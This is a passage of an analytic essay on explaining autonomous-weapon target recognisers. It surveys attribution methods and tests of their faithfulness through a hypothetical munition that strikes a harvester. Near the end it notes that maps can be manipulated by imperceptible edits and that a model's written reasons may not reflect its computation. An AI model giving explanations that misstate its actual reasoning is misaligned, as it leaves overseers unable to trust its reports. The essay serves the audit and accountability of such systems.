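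The two inquiries mostly support this reply. The NTSB found fault with Uber's management without explaining any of the system's labels, and Hawley traced the Patriot failures to decisions by people. The Patriot cases also show that a transparent system would not guarantee accountability. People had written the classification rules, yet Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted over the Navy jet. If armies rarely punish anyone for mistakes by a system whose rules they can read, the neural network is not the main obstacle to accountability.

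The reply works best for the state, which could compensate the family without an explanation of the network. It works less well in a criminal court, where a prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew. Suppose the commander had ignored a warning from testing that harvesters score highly when their unloading pipes are out, but this harvester's pipe was folded away. The warning would still apply if the network also responded to the folded pipe, but if the harvester's warm engine and long body raised the score, the warning may have been about a different fault. The logs would record 0.91 in either case, so the prosecutor would need an explanation of the score to know whether the warning applied.

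## How explanation methods work on image recognition networks

To know whether the warning about unloading pipes applied to the harvester, the prosecutor would have to find out what in the picture raised the score to 0.91. Several methods try to answer this. Most take the trained network and one image as input, leave the network unchanged, and return a number for how much each pixel or region contributed to the score. Engineers usually display these numbers as an attribution map. The methods define "contributed" differently, so they can give different maps for the same score even when every program works correctly.

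### Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the calculus that training applies to the weights and applied it to the pixels. They kept the weights fixed and computed how much a class's raw total S would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For an image with one channel, such as an infrared frame, the map's value at row i and column j is

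M(i, j) = |∂S/∂I(i, j)|,

where I(i, j) is the brightness of that pixel. One backward pass through the network gives all the values, so the method is very fast.

A high value over the harvester's pipe would mean that slight changes in the pipe's brightness affect the howitzer score a lot. Because the formula discards the sign, the map would not show whether a hotter pipe raises or lowers the score.

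The slope also describes only the effect of slight changes, so it can be badly misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input x. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient saliency assigns no importance to the input, although the output depends entirely on it. Gradient saliency could similarly assign no importance to a gun barrel so hot that a little more heat makes no difference to the score.

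Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a baseline image x′, often a completely black one. The program makes a series of images that fade from the baseline to the real picture, computes the slopes for each, and averages them. It then multiplies each pixel's average slope by the difference between that pixel and the baseline:

contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

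Here F is the score and α runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (real picture). In the tiny network, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the input a contribution of 1, which is correct. The contributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), so if the black image scores about 0, the method divides the whole 0.91 among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 calls to the network per image.

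The choice of baseline affects the resulting map. A pixel with the same value as the baseline gets a contribution of zero, regardless of how the network uses it. In a thermal image that shows hot objects as white and cold ones as black, a cold barrel gets a contribution of zero against a black baseline, even if the network recognised the howitzer by the barrel's dark outline. A white baseline would give a different map.

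Mathematical proofs do not show which baseline is right. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only their method has every property on a list of desirable ones. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and prove new versions with different lists. But these proofs concern how to divide the score once somebody has picked a baseline. An investigator who shows a court such a map should therefore state its baseline, and preferably show maps for several baselines.

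### Grad-CAM

Each convolutional layer produces new pictures, called feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used the last convolutional layers in *Grad-CAM* because they expected the maps there to represent parts of objects while keeping their rough positions.

Grad-CAM computes the slope of the class's raw total y with respect to every cell of every feature map Aᵏ. The average slope over the Z cells of a map is that map's weight, αₖ:

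αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

The program then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative results to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 2 and −1. A cell where they have the values 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and shows up brightly. A cell with the values 0 and 4 gets −4, which becomes 0. The map therefore leaves out any cell whose total counts against the class.

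Grad-CAM is better than many pixel-level methods at separating classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, its map for "cat" covered only the cat, while an older method produced nearly the same picture for both animals. An investigator could compare Grad-CAM's maps for "howitzer" and "truck" in the same way.

The map is coarse, however, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. If the munition's network had the same grid, each cell would cover about 46 by 46 pixels of a 640-pixel frame. A distant harvester might fit inside one cell, in which case the map could not distinguish its pipe from its engine or from the ground beside it.

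### Occlusion

The most direct method is to cover part of the picture and measure how the score changes. To test whether a network used the object itself or its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the most likely label became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to writing on the car, but the final classification was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside a network therefore does not show that the output depends on it.

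The simplest measure of a region's importance is the fall in the score when that region is covered. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) instead uses the relative fall, 1 − pᴹ/p, where p is the original output and pᴹ is the output with the mask in place. Every pixel the mask covers gets this value. The program repeats this for many masks, adds up the results and rescales them to sum to 1.

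Occlusion is slow compared with a single backward pass. Moving a 40-pixel square across a 640-pixel frame in steps of 20 pixels takes 961 runs, or more than four seconds at the 4.5 milliseconds per image that Safdar and colleagues reported. An operator with ten seconds to abort could hardly wait that long, but an investigator could.

Occlusion also has a practical advantage for a state that buys its weapons abroad. Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network, whereas occlusion only requires feeding in pictures and reading the scores. A foreign maker could allow this without handing over the weights.

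### Shapley values

Covering one region at a time can miss how features work together. Shapley values, which come from game theory, were designed to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a network's output among its input features, and called the method SHAP. For M features, the value of feature i is

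φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features, and f(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. In effect, the program adds the features one by one in every possible order, measures how much the score changes when feature i is added, and averages those changes.

Suppose an image shows a howitzer in a field, and the recogniser's score depends on two features, the hull and the background. The score is 0 with neither, 0.4 with the hull alone, 0.3 with the background alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the hull first raises the score by 0.4, and adding it second raises the score by 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.9. The hull's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.5. The background adds 0.3 if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.4.

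Occlusion starts from the full picture, which scores 0.9. Covering the hull lowers the score by 0.6, to 0.3, and covering the background lowers it by 0.5, to 0.4.

| Measure | Hull | Field background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with that feature alone | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Fall when covered | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Shapley values and occlusion give different numbers because the hull and the background together score 0.2 more than the sum of their separate scores. Shapley values split this extra 0.2 equally between the two features, while occlusion counts all of it for each feature. The drops in score under occlusion therefore add up to more than the score for both features together.

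Integrated gradients could give different numbers again. Let h and b be the strengths of the hull and the background, from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.4h + 0.3b + 0.2hb, integrated gradients give the hull 0.5 and the background 0.4, the same as the Shapley values. If it is 0.4h + 0.3b + 0.2h²b, they give about 0.53 and 0.37. Both formulas produce the four scores in the example and differ only for half-faded pictures, which the munition would never encounter. Sundararajan and colleagues describe another case, where integrated gradients give one of two inputs all the credit and Shapley values divide it evenly, and call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

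An investigator can avoid some of this by asking a narrower question, such as whether the munition would have dived without the background. Occlusion shows directly that it would not have, because hiding the background lowers the score to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.8. Subtracting the background's Shapley value from 0.9 would give 0.5, a score the recogniser did not produce for any of the four pictures.

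### What the howitzer example reveals

All three measures attribute a large share of the score to the background, which indicates that the recogniser relies on it. This is useful to a reviewer because it suggests that the munition might fail to recognise the same howitzer on a paved road, and that objects in fields start with a higher score than they should.

But the numbers in the table don't show whether the munition would attack a truck in that field. It would fly on if the truck's body added nothing to the score, leaving it at 0.3, but it would dive if the network responded to the body as it does to a howitzer's hull, raising the score to 0.9. Both outcomes are consistent with the table, because every number in it comes from an altered version of one picture of a howitzer. Someone has to run pictures of trucks through the network to find out, and the explanation gives them a reason to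 start with trucks in fields.

The meaning of "the background alone" is also less clear than the example suggests. A network needs a value for every pixel, so a program cannot just leave the hull out. Lundberg and Lee define the score with a missing feature as the average score expected given the remaining features. To make this computable, they often assume that features are independent. That assumption is false for training pictures in which every howitzer stands on flattened ground. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that combinations of real and substituted features may be unlike anything in the training data and so distort the results. Researchers have tested how far such problems make attribution maps inaccurate.

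With many features, exact Shapley values also take too long. Dividing a frame into 20 regions gives 1,048,576 combinations, or about 79 minutes of computing at 4.5 milliseconds each. SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample, using a variant of LIME. LIME makes many copies of a picture in which it has replaced some regions with an average of nearby pixels, and fits a simple sum to the scores:

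g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M,

where each z is 1 if a region is present and 0 if it is not. Copies closer to the original count for more. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular way of weighting the copies yields Shapley values. LIME's usual weights do not, so its contributions need not add up to the score.

### Counterfactuals and concepts

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different result. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of a bank telling an applicant that the loan would have been approved with $1,000 less debt. For the harvester, the explanation might be that the score would have fallen below 0.8 if the unloading pipe had been folded away, which a court could easily understand.

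Finding the right change is harder in a picture than in a loan application. The smallest change to the pixels may be a pattern too faint to see, which would give the court no information about pipes. Engineers can restrict the search to changes that people recognise, such as removing a part of the vehicle, but then they have to decide which changes to try. Rudin points out that the "minimal" change may also differ from person to person. Similarly, folding the pipe might save one harvester but not another with a hotter engine.

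Concept-based methods start with ideas that people already use, such as "barrel", "tracks" or "flattened ground". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress report by Gunning and Aha, describes one such method from a team led by the company Charles River Analytics. The team's program searches a network for its representations of concepts the user has defined. It then systematically adds or removes those concepts and builds a model of how each one affects the output. An explanation might then be that flattened ground raises the howitzer score in most pictures, which is closer to what a reviewer needs than a hundred separate maps.

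However, a reviewer can only learn about concepts that someone has defined, just as Boothby's testers can only check for the causes they have listed.

Simonyan and colleagues tried to visualise a class without naming any concepts in advance. They started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to maximise S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the network's score for the class and the second term keeps the pixel values from growing too large. Each resulting image mixed several aspects of the class. For a howitzer recogniser, such an image might contain fragments of barrels or of the ground, and a person would have to interpret it.

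### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks engineers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque networks afterwards. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

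An explanation that predicts a network's outputs well may still rely on different features from the network. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The simple model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race in the data, such as age and criminal history. Similarly, a simple model might predict the munition's scores from vehicle type when the network was responding to the ground under each type.

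Rudin also criticizes attribution maps for showing which part of a picture matters but not how the network uses it. She shows a photograph of a husky with one map for the label "Siberian husky" and another for "transverse flute". The two maps look almost the same, although the second clearly doesn't justify labeling the dog a flute.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong works well against LIME, which replaces the network with a simple sum. It is less convincing against occlusion, which measures the network itself. A statement such as "the score fell by 0.5 when we covered the field" can be true without being complete. Rudin accepts that explanations can catch some faults. She mentions an X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine, and says that even an explainable model would have exposed the problem.

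Rudin calls it a myth that models must be opaque to be accurate, which is the usual reason for tolerating opaque models. In data from one Florida county, a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. On data about New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1% in performance, and her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

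These examples use tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, whereas the pixels of an infrared image mean nothing on their own. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and that interpretability is much harder to define there. Her theoretical reason for optimism is that limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large set of such models probably includes one that people can understand. That is plausible, but nobody can be sure it holds for recognizing howitzers until somebody builds such a model.

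Rudin also proposes two rules that would be easier to enforce than a general demand for explainability. One would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A weapon reviewer could check compliance with either rule by comparing error rates. States would still need to agree on what counts as interpretable, which she says depends on the field.

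### Prototype networks and their accuracy

The best-known attempt to build an interpretable image network came from Rudin's own group. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. An ordinary convolutional network first turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each a list of numbers that describes one patch. The network also stores ten prototypes for each class, which are lists of the same length. For each prototype, it finds the patch at the smallest distance d and computes the similarity

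log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. This is large for a close match and near zero for a poor one. The total for a class is a weighted sum of the similarities.

During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture of the same class, so that people can look at it. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the network computed a similarity score of 6.499 between the bird's head and a stored head, and 4.392 between its wing and a stored wing. The network used these scores to classify the bird, so the explanation is part of the computation rather than a guess made afterward.

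If the munition had used such a network, investigators might have found that the harvester's pipe matched a stored picture of a gun barrel, but they would still not know why. The network compares patches by the distance between their lists of learned numbers, and these two might be close because both show something long, something hot or something in front of a pale sky. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, tried to reduce this problem by showing several training patches for each prototype, so that a viewer can see what they have in common, such as the same shade of blue.

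Prototypes could also reveal that a network relies on the background. Chen and colleagues found that when the training patches nearest to a prototype came from several classes, the prototype usually showed background, and a program could remove it automatically. The program would not remove a prototype of flattened ground if only howitzers stood on such ground in the training pictures, because the nearest patches would all come from howitzers. But a reviewer who looked through the ten howitzer prototypes could notice that one showed only ground.

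Chen and colleagues tested six standard networks on cropped photographs of 200 bird species, with and without the prototype layer.

| Base network | Accuracy without prototypes | Accuracy with prototypes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
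| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

The prototype layer improved the two weakest networks and made the other four worse. A designer would presumably choose the best network of each kind, which was 82.3% accurate without prototypes and 80.2% accurate with them. That difference of 2.1 percentage points means about 12% more mistakes. On 196 models of car, accuracy with and without prototypes differed by at most 3%.

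Chen and colleagues combined three prototype networks and reached 84.8% accuracy on the birds, close to the best networks of the time. The comparison in the table is fairer, since engineers can combine ordinary networks too. Cropping also helped, as the prototype version of VGG-19 scored 78.0% on cropped photographs but only 72.7% on whole ones.

For clear photographs, this kind of interpretability seems to reduce performance only slightly. A weapon designer cannot assume the loss would be as small for a howitzer 3 km away in an infrared image, where the barrel may be only a few pixels wide and there may be few separate parts to compare.

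### DARPA's programme

Rudin's main example of the supposed trade-off was a graph in DARPA's 2016 call for research on explainable AI. It placed neural networks high on performance and low on explainability, and decision trees the reverse. She objected that the graph was not based on data and that its axes had no units. Gunning and Aha, who describe DARPA's programme as insiders, call the graph "notional" but maintain that the most accurate methods are often the least explainable.

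DARPA planned its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The programme aimed to help users understand AI systems, trust them only as much as they deserve and manage them effectively. The two test areas were the work of intelligence analysts, who sort through large amounts of images and other data, and the work of operators, who decide which tasks to give to autonomous systems.

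Eleven teams developed explanation techniques. Some modified deep networks to learn features that are easier to explain, some built models with a more understandable structure, and some treated the network as a black box and inferred a simpler model from its inputs and outputs, as LIME does. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

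By the time of the 2019 report, the teams had completed their first phase and a first round of formal evaluations. The report describes many techniques under development, but no method that explains every network. DARPA had decided that software could not measure the value of an explanation and that the teams had to test explanations on people. It listed the user's satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust, and the ability to correct errors as measures, but did not list faithfulness separately. A pleasant but false explanation could therefore score well on satisfaction, though it should do worse when users had to predict what the system would do next.

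David Gunning, who managed the programme, gave an example of a useful map in an interview with AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Researchers had trained a network to distinguish wolves from huskies. Every wolf photograph had snow in it and the husky photographs did not, and a map of which parts of the images influenced the network's output showed that it was using the snow. Gunning said that users who saw this would know where the system might make mistakes.

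Gunning's wolves and Rudin's husky are compatible examples, though they seem to support opposite conclusions. A map worked for the wolves because the snow was in a different part of the picture from the animal, so it was enough to know which part the network used. It failed for the husky because the question was how the network had interpreted the dog itself. A map could therefore show quite well that the munition's network relied on flattened ground. But if the network had confused a harvester's warm engine with a howitzer's, the map would highlight the vehicle, just as it would for a correct identification.

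### Features inside the network

Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 is about what the numbers inside a vision network represent. A single number is hard to interpret, perhaps partly because a network represents more features than it has units by storing each feature as a pattern across many units. For example, one pattern might represent "long hot tube" and another "flattened ground", with some units used in both.

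Sparse autoencoders try to separate these patterns. They are small networks that engineers train on the internal numbers of the network they want to study. If a layer describes a patch with 512 numbers, an encoder might convert them into 8,000 new ones, almost all of which are zero for any given patch. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original 512 from the few that are not. In a common version, training minimises

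‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|,

where a is the original list of numbers, â is the rebuilt list and the z's are the new numbers. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second keeps most of the new numbers at zero. The hope is that each new number then stands for one thing that a person can name. To name it, researchers look at the pictures that make it largest.

Sparse autoencoders first became popular for language models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies them to several kinds of image model and reports that the features they find are interpretable. It also uses the features to steer an image generator, which is evidence that they affected its output. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), researchers have found features for parts of objects, textures and other visual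 attributes, but measures of whether a feature means something have to be adapted for images.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a network that classifies pictures of aircraft, which makes it the work closest to a target recogniser. It warns that similar-looking pictures may not be enough to establish that a feature influences the network's output. Ten pictures of gun barrels may all produce a high value for one feature while the howitzer score depends on something else. Researchers therefore also need to change the feature inside the network and see whether the score changes, much as Zeiler and Fergus tested the effect of their grey square.

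If this worked reliably, it would give reviewers a list of what the recogniser responds to in general, including things nobody had thought to test, which attribution maps cannot provide. Reviewers could look for "flattened ground" on the list, switch that feature off and measure how many howitzers the network still found. Researchers have not settled how far to trust such lists. In September 2026 they were still testing how interpretable the features in vision networks are, as in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which cites earlier work on whether sparse autoencoders do better than random baselines.

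## Tests of whether attribution maps describe the network truthfully

An attribution map of the harvester might highlight the unloading pipe because the network relied on the pipe, or because the method highlights sharp edges in every picture. The two maps could look the same, but only the first would be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computed. Nobody has a list of a deep network's true reasons to check a map against.

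Researchers test attribution maps in cases where they know how a faithful map should behave. For example, the map should change if they erase everything the network has learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, so a good result on one test may not carry over to another.

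### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a network trained on photographs and replaced its weights with random values layer by layer, starting with the last. They recomputed the attribution maps after each step. By the end the network could not recognise anything, so a map that explained what the network had learned should have looked very different.

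Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, gave the same maps however many layers were randomised, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that needs no training. A reviewer using either method would get much the same map of a howitzer from a trained recogniser as from an untrained one.

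In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their contribution stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, stopped matching the original almost immediately, and a map that shows only sizes would not reveal this.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels. The network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. Its integrated-gradients maps of handwritten digits still showed the shape of the digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake them for maps of a properly trained network.

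*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the task. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from the ones they produced for a random network. The criticism is fair because in a picture with one object on an empty background, a method has little else to highlight.

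Passing the test shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it describes their effect correctly. The test takes little computation, though, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts it to detectors, the kind of network in the munition. A reviewer who receives maps from a manufacturer should ask for the test result.

### Planting a spurious feature

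Successes such as the wolves and the snow suggest that maps can expose spurious features, but practitioners in several studies struggled to find such features. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tried to resolve this conflict by planting spurious features in training images. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. They counted a network as relying on the feature only if adding it to other pictures made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class.

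When a picture contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. No method reliably revealed the blurred background. The maps also highlighted the tag when a network ignored it, with similarities to the ideal map of 0.46 to 0.61. A map that highlights flattened ground is therefore a reason to suspect that the recogniser uses the ground, but only weak evidence that it does.

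A reviewer who does not suspect a tag may look only at pictures without one. The researchers compared maps of such pictures from networks that relied on the tag with maps from networks that did not, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the reliance. Their results for the hand X-rays are less clear, because three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak. But a reviewer would have no clean network for comparison, and an odd-looking map of an untagged hand would not point to a tag.

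The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious features. The median answers for a classifier that relied on one were:

| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
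|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient maps averaged over noisy copies (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the classifier. The other explanations made people more hesitant, but those who saw influential training pictures also gave a sound classifier a 3.

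*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score methods on unknown spurious features. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective", a modest claim that is compatible with the practical advice from Adebayo and colleagues. To check a suspected feature, engineers should take pictures that contain it and make maps for the class associated with it. Because the maps can give false alarms, engineers should then change the feature and see whether the class score changes.

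### Deleting the important pixels

If a map is faithful, removing the pixels it ranks highest should lower the score a lot. Suppose two maps of the harvester each mark a tenth of the picture. Removing the pixels marked by the first map lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.30, and removing those marked by the second lowers it only to 0.80, so the first map did better at finding pixels the score depends on. Researchers also remove the lowest-ranked pixels first. If the map is faithful, the network should then stay accurate for longer.

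The program has to replace the removed parts of the image with something, and the choice can affect the result. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean and blurred replacements. In a thermal image where black means cold, the network might respond to a black patch as it would to a cold object.

A test called Remove and Retrain avoids some of this by retraining the network on pictures with the holes in them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that the test needs access to the model. Another drawback for weapon reviews is that the retrained network is not the one in the munition and may learn to use other features.

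A network can also give a masked picture the same score as the original but compute it differently. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore checks whether the network's internal values for the masked picture resemble those for the original. If the harvester still scored 0.91 with only its pipe visible, the pipe would be enough for that score, but the network might have used something else in the full picture.

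Some tests favour certain methods. Integrated gradients passes any test of whether the contributions add up to the score, because its formula guarantees that they do. Deleting single pixels is a poor test of coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's, so *NObSP* (2026) deletes whole regions for those maps. It concludes that no single measure is neutral.

In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) let the user set how faithful an explanation has to be. Their program then looks for a part of the picture that is enough to preserve the network's prediction, whatever the rest contains. They tried five explanation methods on six sets of images, and FastSHAP, a fast way to estimate Shapley values, did best. Finding such a part would be useful to an investigator, although another part of the picture might also be enough.

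Researchers can also alter features inside a network instead of pixels. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features found by sparse autoencoders, apparently in a language model. SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the effects of altering the features, and they did not significantly predict whether an effect would be positive or negative. Results may differ for image recognisers, but a reviewer most needs to know the direction of an effect, such as whether snow raises or lowers the howitzer score.

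### Disagreement between methods

Using several methods and trusting what they agree on may not avoid these problems, because the methods may disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen methods disagree.

How much the methods disagree on photographs depends on whether they rank regions or single pixels. When LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions, the correlation between their rankings was 0.90. When integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked pixels, it was 0.001, no better than chance. Ranking pixels is a strict comparison, since two maps can highlight the same part of a picture and still order its pixels differently, but a correlation this low still suggests that the methods disagree.

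Two attribution maps can disagree without either being wrong. In the earlier example, Shapley values and occlusion gave the howitzer's hull different numbers because they measure different things. Maps that agree may still be unfaithful, since their methods can share errors. LIME and SHAP, for instance, may do so because both hide regions and fit a simple sum to the scores.

The data scientists had no good way to choose between conflicting maps. In an online study, 86% of responses showed people either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. In a court case, each side could present the map that suited it, and both could have applied their methods correctly.

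### Small changes that alter the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed 512 photographs in ways that people could hardly see and that left the network's labels the same. When they randomly made every pixel 8 units brighter or darker, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000, though the overall shape of the attribution maps did not change much. Changes designed to mislead altered the maps more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, such changes moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it.

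Someone who wanted to hide the reason for a strike could edit a stored image in the same way, and the score would not reveal the edit. Investigators should therefore insist on the original frame and proof that nobody has edited it.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that their result does not mean the methods are broken. A gradient map shows how sensitive the network is to small changes in one particular picture, and that sensitivity may really differ for a slightly altered picture. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) therefore call for tests that account for differences in the network's output, so that they expose weaknesses in the method and not in the network. The distinction may not matter much to an investigator, because even an accurate map is a poor explanation of why the munition dived at a harvester if it changes with invisible noise.

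### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a limit on a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. These methods are complete, meaning that the features' contributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score. They are also linear, which here means that if a network just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the value it would get on its own.

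A network whose only feature is the brightness of the ground shows the problem. The brightness is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the real picture.

| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 1 | Score at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A complete method must attribute 0.5 to the ground in all three networks, because each score rises from 0 to 0.5. Slightly brighter ground would leave A's score the same, raise B's and lower C's, but nobody could tell from the 0.5 which network they had.

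The theorem extends this to networks with many features. For any behaviour near the real picture and any contribution, some network has both. Suppose a reviewer uses the contributions to decide whether a network responds to small changes in the ground. Let sensitivity be the chance of catching a network that does, and specificity the chance of clearing one that does not, each in the worst case. Then

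sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

and tossing a coin already achieves 1.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its real value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the reviewer is asking about. It also assumes that the possible networks are flexible enough to behave one way near the picture and another way further from it, as neural networks of moderate size are. If the reviewer knew that the network was a simple weighted sum, the theorem would not apply.

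A legal reviewer therefore cannot accept a SHAP or integrated-gradients map alone as proof that the recogniser ignores the ground, even if the map gives the ground a contribution of zero. Nor does a positive contribution prove that increasing that feature would raise the score. The theorem does not cover occlusion or Grad-CAM in general, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that plain gradients can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes.

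The theorem is also about the worst case, and networks trained on real data might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of three sets of images. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the methods could predict the effect on the output. All of the methods, including gradients and LIME, performed close to chance. This test may be too pessimistic because a reviewer would care more about regions than single pixels, although the theorem also extends to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for some very simple functions, but that attributions to groups of features can succeed.

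Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the network many times to answer it. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of networks that respond to a 5% change in ten pixels, without false alarms. At 4.5 milliseconds per image, that would take the munition's network 90 seconds. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the score can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. But a reviewer who suspects the network relies on the ground around a howitzer can test a narrower question without a map, such as whether howitzers still score 0.8 on asphalt.

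### Written reasons

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and generates a written answer. If a future weapon used one, the model could generate a sentence stating that it had identified a howitzer by the long barrel and tracked hull. An operator would find this much easier to read than an attribution map, but the model might have produced the sentence without relying on either feature.

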